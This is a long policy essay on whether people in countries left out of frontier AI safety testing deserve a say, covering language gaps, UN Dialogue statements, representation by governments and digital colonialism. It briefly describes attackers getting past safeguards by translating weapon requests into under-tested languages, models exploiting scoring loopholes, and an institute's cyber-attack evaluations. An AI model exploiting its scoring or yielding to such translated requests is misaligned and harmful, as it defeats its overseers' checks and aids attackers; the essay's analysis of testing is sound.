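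### From the choice of a test to a person harmed

A testing decision can affect people in an excluded country by leading to a repair or a warning. In a repair, the developer fixes a fault that the test found, or holds the model back, so the version that reaches the country does less damage. Testers can also warn people about what they found, so that people can protect themselves whatever the developer does.

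The argument that testing decisions affect which faults get repaired starts from the fairly strong premise that what testers look for largely determines what they find. An English test about nerve agents won't reveal bad medical advice in Amharic. But developers also run their own tests, and outside researchers examine models after release, so they may find a fault that an institute misses.

The link from a finding to a release decision is much weaker. The institutes generally can't compel a developer to do anything, and according to the UN panel, government experts mostly receive the testing data that developers choose to share. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview after its own testing, as Tuhu Nugraha recounts in Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma*. The British institute's published results don't mention the institute having any part in that decision.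 An African official working alongside the British testers might therefore have had little influence over the most important decision, which was whether to restrict the model.

A repair must also still work when people use the model. Developers keep changing their models, and a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language.

The last step, from a released model to an injured person, depends on local conditions. The UN panel finds that the Global South is disproportionately exposed because it relies on foreign software and has less capacity to limit damage or recover from it. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and that the region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, against the 4.45 that the World Health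 Organization considers necessary for universal coverage.

Low adoption gives some protection, since nobody can hack a clinic's paper records, but that protection is shrinking. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to put AI tools into 1,000 primary healthcare clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Both too much and too little testing could harm patients there. The UN panel cites studies in Kenya in which AI support for clinicians improved outcomes, and where health workers are so scarce, delaying a useful tool can lead to deaths.

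People can have a serious stake in whether a test is run even if it probably won't prevent harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that one extra test has a 20% chance of finding a fault everyone else would miss. The developer then has a 50% chance of repairing it, and the repair has a 50% chance of working in the version and language people use. Running the test reduces the danger by 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%. If the danger was a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths, the expected loss falls from 100 lives to 95. Saving five lives would justify a few weeks of an institute's time. But if the developer ignores the result, the fault remains, and the test can help only as a warning.

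### Severe risks in African conditions

Ireri and colleagues make the most detailed case that current tests overlook dangers to excluded countries. They define a severe AI risk as a material risk that a frontier system will cause the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic loss and damage equal to 5% of a country's GDP. A risk of hundreds of deaths within a few weeks also counts.

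Ireri and colleagues differ from the companies mainly in their economic threshold, which is 5% of a country's GDP. They report that Anthropic and OpenAI set theirs at hundreds of billions of dollars. A $200 billion disaster would cost Britain about 6% of its GDP, which it could cover by borrowing. The same loss would be about one and a half times Kenya's GDP. Five per cent of GDP is $180 billion in Britain, which is close to the companies' threshold, but it is $6.5 billion in Kenya and about $40 million in São Tomé and Príncipe. If a model helped thieves take $7 billion from Kenyan mobile-money accounts, the loss would be a national crisis for Kenya but fall far below the companies' threshold.

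This matters more for deciding which dangers to test for than for running the tests. An institute can use much the same test to check whether a model can break into a bank, whichever country the bank is in. But a developer that looks only for losses in the hundreds of billions may never consider the risks to mobile money.

The paper's taxonomy describes how such a harm could come about. A hazard is the source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets the danger do damage, and exposure is the extent of contact between them. Ireri and colleagues illustrate this with the World Health Organization's malaria eradication campaign, which began in 1955 and used much the same strategy everywhere. It succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa. The hazard was the same, but Africa was more vulnerable because its health systems were too weak to treat existing cases while the money went to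 eradication, and more exposed because malaria affected far more places there.

A risk must meet two further conditions to count as severe. The harm must be sudden, and frontier AI must be a necessary amplifier, meaning that the harm would not have reached the threshold without it. Incitement to ethnic violence shows how demanding the second condition is. Ireri and colleagues want tests of whether a model can write propaganda fitted to local divisions, which could be spread by radio or text message to people who are offline. But radio stations incited mass killing in Rwanda in 1994 without any AI. Such a risk qualifies only if violence that would otherwise stay below the threshold would cross it because of the model, and that is very hard to establish in advance.

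They claim that Western tests do not carry over because evaluators can make two mistakes. One is to test a model's outputs without the people, power supply and institutions around it. The other is to assume that a result from one society holds in another. The paper bases its argument on differences in conditions and on past disasters, and doesn't measure how often models that passed a Western test later failed in Africa.

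The claim is also truer of some tests than of others. Ireri and colleagues concede that misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what people intended, works the same way everywhere. A model trained to maximise a score will exploit loopholes in the scoring whether it is used in Lagos or London, though African languages and conditions may expose faults that stay hidden elsewhere. The same seems true of dangerous abilities, since a model that can write working attack code in a British laboratory can also write it in Nairobi. However, the estimate of how much damage would follow doesn't carry over.

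This suggests a useful division of labour, which the paper proposes as a way of consulting experts. AI specialists would estimate what a model can do, and African public health officials, biosecurity specialists and conflict analysts would estimate what would happen if someone used that ability in Africa. An institute could adopt this without giving foreign governments a vote or access to its laboratory, but it would have to ask the African experts before deciding which abilities were worth testing.

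### Languages that safety testing neglects

The clearest cases of testing choices affecting excluded countries involve language. The UN panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. It cites Wang and colleagues' 2024 study of model safety across languages and Nigatu and colleagues' 2025 study of machine translation in healthcare. The panel also says that, in recent studies, the performance gap between dominant and neglected languages is not narrowing.

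Its most alarming examples are in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has turned smallpox into syphilis and gonorrhoea into diabetes. It has also mistranslated "antibiotics", so that patients were told they had received intravenous insecticides. Tests in English can't find this kind of fault. However, the panel doesn't say how often these errors occur and attributes them to machine translation in general, so the examples don't show that any particular frontier model fails this way.

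Weak safety in a neglected language creates two problems. A Tigrinya speaker may get dangerous advice, which mainly harms Tigrinya speakers. But anyone with a translation tool can also exploit a safeguard that fails in Tigrinya, including an attacker in Europe who wants help with a pathogen. American and British testers therefore have a selfish reason to look for safeguards that attackers could exploit, and much less reason to look for dangerous advice to Tigrinya speakers. A tester who cared only about national security might check whether the model refuses a request in Tigrinya for a weapon, but never check whether it can translate a prescription.

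The chain from testing decisions to their effects on people is relatively short here. Somebody chooses which languages to test, native speakers can recognise a bad answer, and the developer can retrain the model or warn hospitals not to rely on it. Speakers of a language left out of testing therefore have a direct interest in that choice.

### Model risks and deployment risks

In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Liz Orembo (2026) distinguishes model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which arise after release, when the system interacts with particular institutions and people. A system that can deceive its users or help with a biological attack poses a model risk. Her examples of deployment risks include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers, a digital identity scheme that citizens can't refuse, and automated welfare decisions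 with no appeal.

Orembo concludes that a model can pass every frontier safety test and still be unsafe elsewhere. She adds that many safety measures assume working courts, data protection authorities and a press able to expose failures. A published report about a faulty model may lead to a lawsuit in one country and have no effect in another.

This is a good criticism of treating a passed test as proof that a model is safe everywhere, but a weaker argument for joining frontier testing. If a lender in Kampala refuses credit to market traders because they have no payslips, an extra official in the British institute won't help them. The lender's system may not even use a frontier model. Somebody needs to test that system on the records of actual applicants and have the authority to make the lender change it.

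The government where the system operates often has that authority already. Rwanda, for example, could require a trial in Kinyarwanda before its clinics bought an AI tool, without US permission. The UN panel supports this kind of testing, saying that evaluators must examine the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users. It cites a health assistant in one country's national app that sorted patients with 93% accuracy, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product. A test of general medical knowledge might not have revealed that difference.

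Orembo draws largely the same conclusion. She says Africa needs institutions that can produce their own evidence about safety, and proposes a regional institute under the African Union, since few of the continent's 54 countries could build one alone. Segun and colleagues also propose an African institute, with an early warning system and tests in more than 25 African languages.

The two kinds of testing still depend on each other. A regional institute could discover that a model misreads dosages in Hausa, but only the developer could repair the model itself. Finding the fault before release would protect patients from the faulty version. Deployment testers therefore have a reason to want early access or a reliable way to report faults when the problem is a language failure or a weak safeguard, but little reason to want either when it is an unfair lending or welfare rule.

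Ireri's group and Orembo both object to the present tests but want different changes. Ireri and colleagues accept the institutes' concern with sudden catastrophe and want it to take account of weak infrastructure. Orembo is mainly concerned with what she calls "slow violence". A credit system that impoverished people over ten years would not meet the requirement that harm be sudden, so an institute could adopt the whole severe-risk taxonomy and still miss most of what worries her.

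### Time to prepare

Nugraha argues in Modern Diplomacy that frontier risks may spread everywhere, while early warning, access for testing and the capacity to evaluate models remain limited to a small group. Countries outside that group have less information and less time to prepare, and little influence over what counts as harm or how much risk is acceptable. He wants them to share warnings, run exercises in sectors such as banking and energy, and obtain limited testing partnerships.

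The Mythos episode supports part of this, since the Glasswing partners got a head start on repairs. But they got it as defenders, whereas testers have the smaller advantage of learning sooner what a model can do.

Publication reduces that advantage further. The British institute's results were public by 14 April 2026, within a week of Anthropic's announcement. A government that read them still had some time, though perhaps not long, before criminals could buy the same ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and launched without catastrophe. This is some evidence against the more frightening predictions, but it's weak evidence about small countries, because a loss that would cripple São Tomé and Príncipe might hardly be noticed abroad.

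Early notice is useful only to someone who can act on it. Segun and colleagues found that 26.8% of the states they measured had done anything concrete about the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. But Africa has computer incident response teams that could receive a confidential warning and pass it to banks and power companies. Nugraha's argument is therefore a good reason to give excluded states results early. It is a weaker reason to let them help choose the tests, except where the warning they need depends on a test nobody plans to run.

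### What outsiders could do with the Mythos results

The published British tests show how much a warning can offer. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also made by Anthropic.

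The simulated attack was easier than many real ones because there were no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that AISI later received a newer version, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the improvement from three to six could be luck, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. The better evidence of progress is that the newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. A government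 that relied on the April results would have had an outdated picture within weeks and would have depended on AISI to correct it.

Officials in an excluded state could use these results without access to the model. AISI recommends regular security updates, strict access control, careful configuration and thorough logging, and a hospital in Lusaka can follow that advice as well as one in Leeds. The results also give a ministry a reason to fund these measures now. In one respect they apply better to a poorer state than to Britain, because AISI tested something close to a small network that nobody monitors.

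The ministry can't learn from the results which of its machines an attacker could enter, or whether the model could defeat the local mobile-money system. To find out, it would need the model, or someone willing to run it on the ministry's behalf. AISI also plans to move on to networks with active defences, because undefended ones will soon be too easy to show which of the best models is more capable. That plan is sensible for Britain, but a state with many undefended networks might prefer to know how soon cheap or freely downloadable models will pass the old test, because ordinary criminals could then use them. The tester and the outsider therefore have different interests, even if both act in good faith.

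Money limits what outsiders could do even with full access. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept improving as it used more tokens, the units of text a model processes and customers pay for, up to the test's limit of 100 million. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, quotes Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders must spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. Attackers would usually outspend a poor country's water company. But Breunig's rule overstates the problem for software that many organisations share, because one can pay to find a flaw and all can install the fix.

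### Protection without taking part

Defenders of the present arrangement can use this point to argue that if good testing protects everyone, outsiders benefit without taking part, and adding more governments might only slow testing down.

This reply is strong for some dangers. A pandemic engineered with a model's help would not stay in one country, so British testers who check whether a model can give such help protect Malawians too. The UN panel says the extent of this risk remains poorly understood, but that uncertainty gives Malawi and Britain no reason to want different tests. A developer that strengthens its safeguards after a test in London can use them everywhere it offers the model.

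Shared software spreads the benefits of defensive work in a similar way. According to the United Nations panel, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and, after they began using advanced models, 423 in April 2026. Anyone who updates the browser gets the fixes.

However, the reply fails as an objection to the factual premise, because if good testing protects people in excluded states, then decisions about testing affect them. It might instead show that they have little cause for complaint, because testers who protect their own countries will also protect everyone else. That is plausible for pandemics and popular browsers, but much less so for prescriptions in Tigrinya, fraud on mobile-money platforms or networks without defenders, where the testers' own countries have less at stake.

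Even a shared fix can leave some people worse off for a time, because publishing it along with the flaw protects those who update quickly but helps attackers target those who don't. The UN panel describes a frontier model that turned publicly disclosed flaws in the core of Linux, the system that runs most of the world's servers, into reliable exploits. A hospital that needs six months to update its machines would benefit most from a warning before the flaw became public, but that is when the people who know about it have the strongest reason to tell as few others as possible.

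## Whether governments can claim a say on behalf of the people affected

The all-affected principle gives claims to people, but the demand for a say in testing comes mostly from governments. A patient in Pakistan who might get the wrong dose has an interest in how testers examine a model. It doesn't follow that the Pakistani government may speak for that patient in London or Washington. The argument needs some further steps:

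1. People in excluded states have a claim to be heard about testing.
2. If they can't all exercise the claim themselves, a body that adequately represents them may exercise it for them.
3. Their government adequately represents them for this purpose.
4. So their government may exercise the claim.

The second premise is hard to deny, since testers can't interview billions of people. The third is more doubtful, and whether it holds may depend on the purpose. A government could represent people well enough to receive a warning on their behalf but not to cast a vote for them.

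A society can withhold its consent even when its government takes part in the discussions, and this difference between people and states is easy to overlook. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a transcript of the opening of the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, records Secretary-General António Guterres complaining that an experiment on "our own societies" was going ahead "without consent". A moment later he offered a remedy for states, saying that every country now had a seat at the table.

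### Grounds for letting states speak

States can act on a warning. A health ministry can tell hospitals to stop using a faulty translation tool, and a central bank can order banks to update their systems. This is a good reason to give governments test results, but it doesn't show that they represent anyone, since a power company can also act on a warning without speaking for its customers.

States also have equal standing in international law. The UN Charter rests on the sovereign equality of its members, and Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, call the UN the only forum where every member country has an equal seat. But one vote per country weights people very unequally, giving each citizen of Tuvalu more than 100,000 times the weight of each citizen of India. Sovereign equality is more useful for ruling out some claims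 to represent people, such as American officials claiming to represent Kenyans just because they have a better laboratory.

The remaining argument for governments is that no other body represents a whole population. Trade unions, churches and medical associations each speak for part of one. The Global Cities Hub, which promotes the role of cities in international politics, asked the Geneva meeting to recognise local and regional governments as a distinct kind of participant, because they run many of the services that AI is changing. But a mayor doesn't represent the villages outside the city. The national government is therefore a sensible default, unless there is evidence that it doesn't speak for the people concerned.

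### What governments asked for in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the annual Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The meeting is open to every UN member and is meant for exchanging practices and encouraging common approaches. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* is a machine-made transcript of the session on safety, not an official record, so its wording may not be exact.

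Pakistan made the most direct complaint about testing. Its IT minister, Shaza Fatima Khawaja, said that a few states and companies were setting the benchmarks through national safety institutes and frameworks "in which most of the world has no voice". APP's *AI systems must be developed, used in full compliance with international law*, a report by Pakistan's state news agency, closely matches this account of her speech.

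She asked for safety norms developed under the UN, with all nations taking part as equals. That amounts to a share of design authority, including a vote if the UN process settled disagreements by voting. She also asked for the capacity to verify safety claims through shared tools and pooled expertise, which is a request to run tests. She did not ask for access to unreleased models, and without it Pakistan could test a model only after its public release.

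Costa Rica's science minister, who was co-chairing the session, made a more technical request. She argued that "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence", because the countries with the most computing power have more influence over which risks testers measure and which languages they cover. She proposed that countries agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and methods for evaluating models in many languages before the Dialogue meets again in May 2027. This would also give countries a share of design authority, but only over methods.

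She also wanted countries to work towards recognising one another's tests and certificates. That could matter more to a small country than a seat on a committee. If a Central American laboratory found that a model failed in an Indigenous language, a developer or a foreign regulator would have to treat the result as evidence. But Costa Rica might also end up accepting American certificates for models that nobody had tried in its clinics.

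What South Africa wanted is less clear. Orembo reports that its speaker demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries. The transcript contains only a call for "better coordinated, adaptive, and inclusive governance", with no mention of who should test models. A sentence may be missing before a warning that begins "Otherwise", because the preceding remark, about AI in defence, contains nothing that "Otherwise" could refer to. As transcribed, the request amounts to consultation at most.

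None of the three asked for a veto or a vote on whether a company may release a model. France came closer than any of them to discussing pre-deployment testing, saying that countries must "collectively tackle" the independent evaluation of models before their rollout. Being left out of testing is evidently a problem for some richer countries too. Latvia, which like France is in the EU, asked for help so that every country could take part in evaluation as an equal partner. Latvian has about 2 million speakers, and the country's delegate complained that the gap between large and small languages was widening.

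The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of agreement that the co-chairs saw emerging: AI's promise for development, the divides in computing and skills, human rights, and the need for cooperation. The list does not include who should test frontier models. The Dialogue gave governments a place to state their demands, but the American and British institutes are not obliged to respond.

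### When a government is a poor representative

A government might use its say in testing against its own people. It could use a model with its safeguards off to break into journalists' phones. A detailed report on an unfixed flaw could help it do the same, but a summary that leaves out the method of attack would be much less useful for this.

Even letting governments help choose the questions carries some risk. Khawaja told the session that language, culture and local realities shape what safety means. She is right about medical translation, but a government could use the same reasoning to classify criticism of its leaders as a harm and ask testers to check that models refuse to write it. Pakistan's statement did not propose this, but testers who agreed to accept every government's definition of safety would have no grounds to refuse such a request.

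The people affected may also not be the population of any one country. Tigrinya, which machine translation has handled so dangerously, is spoken in both Eritrea and Ethiopia. Ethiopia's government was at war in Tigray until 2022, so it is an awkward representative for Tigrinya speakers. At the safety session its delegate described a national AI institute, a planned AI university and the prime minister's title as the African Union's champion for AI, but didn't mention any of the country's languages. One short speech proves little, but it does show how a country can speak without raising the problem that most endangers some of its citizens.

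Even a well-meaning government may send people who have never experienced the harm. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which five coalitions of campaign groups wrote after the Dialogue, found that women and Indigenous Peoples were insufficiently represented and that groups outside government had few chances to engage with governments directly. Speakers from governments and other organisations were supposed to alternate in the safety session, but that format does not by itself create discussion. One speaker from an Indian research centre replaced a colleague who couldn't get a visa in time. The coalitions asked the UN to help with visas and called for direct funding so that affected groups can take part in oversight.

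### Representation that doesn't depend on states

Some theorists of democracy would let affected people take part in decisions directly, rather than through their governments. In *The All-Affected Principle and Labor Rights*, the philosopher Carol Gould (2024) distinguishes two reasons for giving people a say. Members of a shared enterprise, such as a state or a firm, should have equal rights to direct it. Outsiders have a right to "democratic input" when a decision could seriously affect their ability to realise their basic human rights. She defines these rights as the conditions for any human life activity at all, so the harm from a mistranslated prescription would easily qualify.

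The input can range from speaking at a forum to taking part as an equal. Gould would give outsiders full rights of participation or representation in some cases where they can expect to be more affected than the people deciding. She also thinks decision-makers have to hear from distant people rather than just imagine what they need. On her account, the right belongs to the patient. A ministry can help the patient exercise it, but testers who hear only from a ministry that suppresses its clinics' complaints haven't heard from the patient.

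Gould suggests that the world may need new regional or global democratic assemblies. One of these could represent Tigrinya speakers on both sides of the border. But someone would have to decide which groups were affected enough to join, and Gould warns that such decisions can reproduce existing power, though she is discussing the all-affected principle as a general basis for democracy. An assembly would also take years to set up, while developers release new models every few months.

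The political theorist Terry Macdonald, in *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy*, starts from existing institutions, including states, companies, charities and informal networks. She wants affected people to have access to the institutions that can advance their interests. She defines those interests as the ends that people themselves think worth pursuing, so a government can't determine its citizens' interests by declaring them.

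Macdonald argues that being close to the source of a harm is a poor guide to where people should take part. Companies often consult the communities they affect, but this often turns into public relations because the company can't or won't serve their interests. If a company is willing to improve its environmental record but lacks the expertise, the affected community may do better in a joint process where governments and charities provide that expertise. If the company is unwilling, the community may do better to join outsiders who can put pressure on it.

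Under the same approach, different people would seek a say in AI testing in different places. Speakers of a neglected language could work with the developer if it was willing, or take their evidence to regulators in countries where it sells the model. Traders who can't get loans would do better to go to whoever supervises the lender.

However, Macdonald's criterion can excuse an institution too easily. An institute that works on national security has little capacity to help with dosage errors, which on her account counts against including patients there. But the patients may object to that narrow remit itself. Macdonald allows for reforming institutions or building new ones in such cases. She also concedes that her approach can leave unjust inequalities unchallenged, and even strengthen unjust institutions by making them seem more legitimate. She replies that she is explaining which institutions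 deserve people's support, and that justice is a separate question.

Campaign groups can't simply replace governments, because nobody elected them either. A London tester may also find a group with foreign funding and good English more easily than an association of rural nurses. But these groups usually have knowledge, and Orembo points out that they often encounter harms long before formal reporting systems record them. That qualifies them to propose a test or dispute a result, but not to vote on a nation's behalf.

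A country's seat does not have to belong only to its government. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes technical standards, has one member per country, and its representative in Geneva said that industry, academics and civil society take part alongside governments. A national committee for AI testing could similarly include hospitals and speakers of minority languages. It would need rules to stop large companies from dominating it, since they can most easily afford to send people to meetings.

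### An unelected government with exposed citizens

In an invented country of eight million people, a military council seized power five years ago and has held no elections. It bought a cheap translation tool, built on a frontier model, for the public clinics, where most patients speak a language in which no institute has tested any model. The tool confuses doses, and patients have no free press or independent court to turn to. The council now asks the British institute for a say in testing the next version.

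The citizens still have their claim, because it rests on what the model could do to them and they didn't choose the council. If the lack of elections cancelled the claim, people who had already lost their vote at home would also lose their protection against a foreign model. They may even have a stronger claim than people in a democracy who use the same tool, since they have fewer other ways to protect themselves.

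How much of this claim the council may exercise depends on the kind of say involved. It should receive a warning about the doses because it runs the clinics. Weather services already work similarly. Celeste Saulo, head of the World Meteorological Organization, told the Geneva session that her organisation has exchanged data across borders for more than 150 years and now does so among 193 countries. Many of those countries have unelected governments, but withholding a cyclone warning from a dictatorship would mainly hurt the people in the cyclone's path. However, the council bought the tool and may want to hide its mistake, so the institute should also publish the warning or send it directly to doctors and aid agencies.

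The council may also propose questions, provided that the institute judges each one on its merits. It is worth finding out whether the model confuses doses, no matter who asks, but not whether it insults the council. Nurses who have emigrated can confirm that the dosing problem is real. The institute could also take reports directly from patients, much as Macdonald wants states to open their complaint procedures to foreigners.

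Access to the model with its safeguards off is different, because the council could use it to hunt its opponents. That is a reason to refuse the council this access, and it would apply equally to an elected government that spied on its critics. The institute could still run the test itself, with help from speakers of the language who live abroad.

A vote would be the hardest form of say to justify. Testers can ignore a bad question, but a vote counts whatever the reasons behind it, and the council would be voting on behalf of people who never authorised it to. Unelected governments do vote at the UN, and there are practical reasons to let them, since other states have to deal with whoever controls a territory. A treaty on testing might give the council a vote for the same reasons, but the all-affected principle wouldn't justify it.

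### Applying the same test to the present testers

An election authorises a government to act for its own voters. A rule that only elected governments could have a say would admit the United States and Britain, but the eight million people in the example have no more authorised the British institute than they have the council. The institute also knows much less about their clinics than the council does. Its defenders can fairly reply that it only tests models and doesn't claim to represent foreigners. But in that case, British elections are no reason to refuse those people a hearing.

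A standard based on possible misuse would be harder for the present testers to meet. The United States and Britain both have agencies that hack foreign targets, and a government that studies a model's hacking abilities learns how to use them. If any possibility of misuse disqualified a government, neither could test models. It makes more sense to ask what would stop the misuse, such as courts, a free press and a firm separation between the testers and the intelligence agencies. Both countries would do far better than the council on this measure, though secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much better.

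Elected governments can also overlook their own citizens. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which studies bias in AI, told the Geneva session that "gold standard" datasets from bodies such as NIST, the US government's standards agency, had often failed to represent people with dark skin, although she said NIST's had since improved. NIST fell short even though millions of dark-skinned Americans could vote. If a government had to represent everyone affected at home before it could test anything, the United States would not have qualified. Buolamwini wants reports of AI harms to record who was hurt as well as which model was at fault. This would help testers in any country identify the people their work has missed.

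## What digital colonialism means and what would make a testing regime colonial

The all-affected principle depends only on what a decision may do to people, so they can be owed a hearing about a test even if nobody has colonised them. The charge of digital colonialism concerns the relationship between those who decide and those who live with the decision. Those who make it accuse the deciders of repeating one of history's great wrongs, so it is graver and harder to prove than a claim under the all-affected principle. Writers use "digital colonialism" in several senses, and the same testing regime can be colonial in one sense but not in another.

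### What the main authors mean by colonial

Kwet (2019), in *Digital colonialism*, used South Africa as a case study to argue that American multinationals exercise imperial control through software, hardware and network connections. In a later essay with the same title, Kwet defines digital colonialism as the use of digital technology to dominate "another nation or territory" politically, economically and socially. He says that classic colonialism depended on owning territory and infrastructure, on extracting labour, knowledge and goods, and on state power. In his account of the modern form, server farms replace heavy machinery, data is the raw material, and low-paid workers in Africa and China label it. Kwet considers this colonial because it keeps the South permanently dependent, supplying cheap inputs and getting finished services back. Microsoft had contracts with at least five of South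 Africa's nine provincial education departments, and he thinks children who learn on a company's software may grow up to be programmers who prefer it.

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias are more concerned with the taking of data, which they call *Data colonialism* (2018). The historian Quinn Slobodian describes one of their favourite comparisons in The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*. Spanish conquerors read the *Requerimiento* to Indigenous people in a language they didn't understand. It told them to accept Spanish rule and the Catholic Church or face enslavement. Couldry and Mejias see something similar in the terms and conditions that people now accept with a click. Earlier writers had offered "data colonialism" only as a metaphor, but Couldry and Mejias (2022) propose in *The Decolonial Turn in Data and Technology Research* that colonial extraction is still a real feature of how capitalism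 accumulates wealth.

In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, Birhane (2020) focuses on companies, though she grants that the line between companies and governments is fuzzy. She considers the companies' conduct colonial because outsiders decide what Africa's problems are and how to solve them. She argues that when Facebook announced in 2016 that it was making a population map of most of Africa, it gave itself authority over what counts as knowledge of the continent's population. Imported solutions can also fail. She cites research that found that mammograms do little to reduce breast cancer deaths in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients are younger, arrive with more advanced disease and have fewer treatments available. Examination by hand works better for these patients. Birhane doesn't reject AI, or even Western AI, and she praises a Kenyan team's model for spotting disease in cassava plants.

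Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, use the broader notion of coloniality, the patterns of power that colonial rule created and that outlived it. On this view, nobody has to intend to dominate anyone. According to RealKM's *Decolonial AI* (2021), a summary of their paper, old values and institutions persist unquestioned in how people develop and use technology. Mohamed and colleagues divide the results into algorithmic oppression, exploitation and dispossession. Zhang and Lu, in *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, explain these respectively as automated decisions that reinforce old hierarchies, the extraction of undervalued labour behind AI systems, and the sidelining of knowledge that computers can't easily process. Among other remedies, Mohamed and colleagues recommend "reverse tutelage", in which the powerful learn from people they usually instruct.

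In *Colonialismo digital*, a 2026 review of 51 academic works, García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo found three uses of the term "digital colonialism". Some authors use it as a metaphor for what technology companies do to users anywhere. Others see a new stage of colonialism in which companies dominate states, including old imperial powers, and one article describes Spain as an incipient digital colony. A third group traces how digital technology continues the subordination of former colonies. The reviewers would keep the term for this third use and call the rest "data extractivism" or "digital coloniality". Their sorting is imperfect, since they cite one work by Couldry and Mejias as an example of the metaphor, which Couldry and Mejias reject, and a later work by the same pair as an example of continuing subordination.

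Although this literature is about Northern dominance, 36 of the 51 works have lead authors employed by institutions in the Global North. But *An intellectual history of digital colonialism* (Nothias, 2025) shows that digital rights activists from the Global South have been developing the idea too.

The metaphor of the colonised user is of little use in an argument about testing. If every chatbot user is colonised, a user in Ohio has the same complaint as one in Malawi, and that complaint is no reason to give Malawi's government in particular a say. Critics of the present arrangement need a sense of "digital colonialism" that applies to some countries and not others.

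### How the charge differs from dependence, inequality and market power

Dependence, inequality and market power can each exist without colonialism. Birhane quotes a figure that Nigeria imports 90% of the software it uses. This makes Nigeria dependent on foreign suppliers, but dependence can be harmless. Most countries import their aircraft, and few of them regard that as colonial. Inequality doesn't require a relationship, since Switzerland would be richer than Malawi if the two had never had any dealings. Market power is a relationship, but it can affect every customer in much the same way. A company that overcharges for cloud computing because it has no rivals will do so in Ohio as well as Accra.

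Calling a relationship colonial adds the claim that one party sets the terms for another and treats it as having no right to contest them. Kwet reports that Microsoft tried to prevent African governments from using GNU/Linux, a free operating system, in ministries and schools. This goes beyond dependence, because the company was trying to stop the governments from ending it. But Microsoft might have lobbied just as hard against free software in a German city. To show that the conduct was colonial and not merely aggressive, Kwet would need to establish that the African governments were in no position to refuse.

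The complaints also call for different remedies. A second supplier may end market power, and money reduces inequality. Neither would satisfy someone who objects that foreigners decide matters that her own country has no standing to contest, even if they decide generously.

### What was wrong with colonial rule besides the violence

Colonial rule involved massacre and slavery, and a testing programme involves neither, but the charge that testing is colonial need not depend on violence. Suppose a foreign power acquired a country peacefully by treaty, and its governor built good hospitals and kept taxes low. Most people would still think he wronged the inhabitants, because they could neither take part in his decisions nor remove him.

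The political theorist Lea Ypi argues that the wrong in cases like this lies in the political association that colonialism creates, which denies one party equal and reciprocal terms. The governor is free to read the inhabitants' petitions or throw them away, and they have no comparable power over his country. Ypi's explanation applies regardless of who owned the land.

A rival account holds that a people has a right to the territory where it has made its life, and that the colonisers wronged it by taking that territory and what the territory contained. Settlers who seized a valley and then offered its inhabitants full and equal votes would still have stolen the valley, a wrong that Ypi's account seems to miss.

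On the territorial account, digital colonialism is mostly a metaphor, because copying a Kenyan farmer's data doesn't deprive her of it the way taking her field would deprive her of land. The account applies more literally to the industry's physical side, such as the mines of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which Kwet says supply more than 70% of the world's cobalt. But institutes can test a model without seizing territory.

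Ypi's account fits testing better, though a critic who uses it has to show that the testers and the excluded state are in an association. Inclusion on bad terms could therefore be more colonial than exclusion. If the American and British institutes leave a state out, they haven't given it any terms that could be unequal. A state is much closer to the colonial pattern if it joins a testing programme, supplies nurses to judge the answers and then has no influence over what happens to the results.

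The critic can answer that the association already exists, since the excluded state's clinics depend on the model and have to accept whatever the testers and the developer decided. That is plausible for a country that relies heavily on the model and can't easily replace it, but much less so for one that hardly uses it.

### Four tests for a testing regime

Together with the works on technology, these two accounts suggest four questions to ask about any testing regime:

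1. Does it take data or labour without fair return?
2. Does it impose foreign standards of harm?
3. Does it deny the other party standing to object?
4. Does it create dependence that is costly to leave?

Each "yes" counts towards the charge.

The question of fair return has a precedent in colonial policing. Kwet points out that imperial powers first tried out policing methods on foreign populations, including fingerprinting in India and South Africa and an American surveillance system in the Philippines that was later used against dissidents in the United States. A recent case comes from safety work itself. Zhang and Lu cite reports that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour evaluating content for AI systems. Contractors in such jobs often have to read violent or otherwise disturbing material to make a model safer, and most of the commercial gain goes elsewhere.

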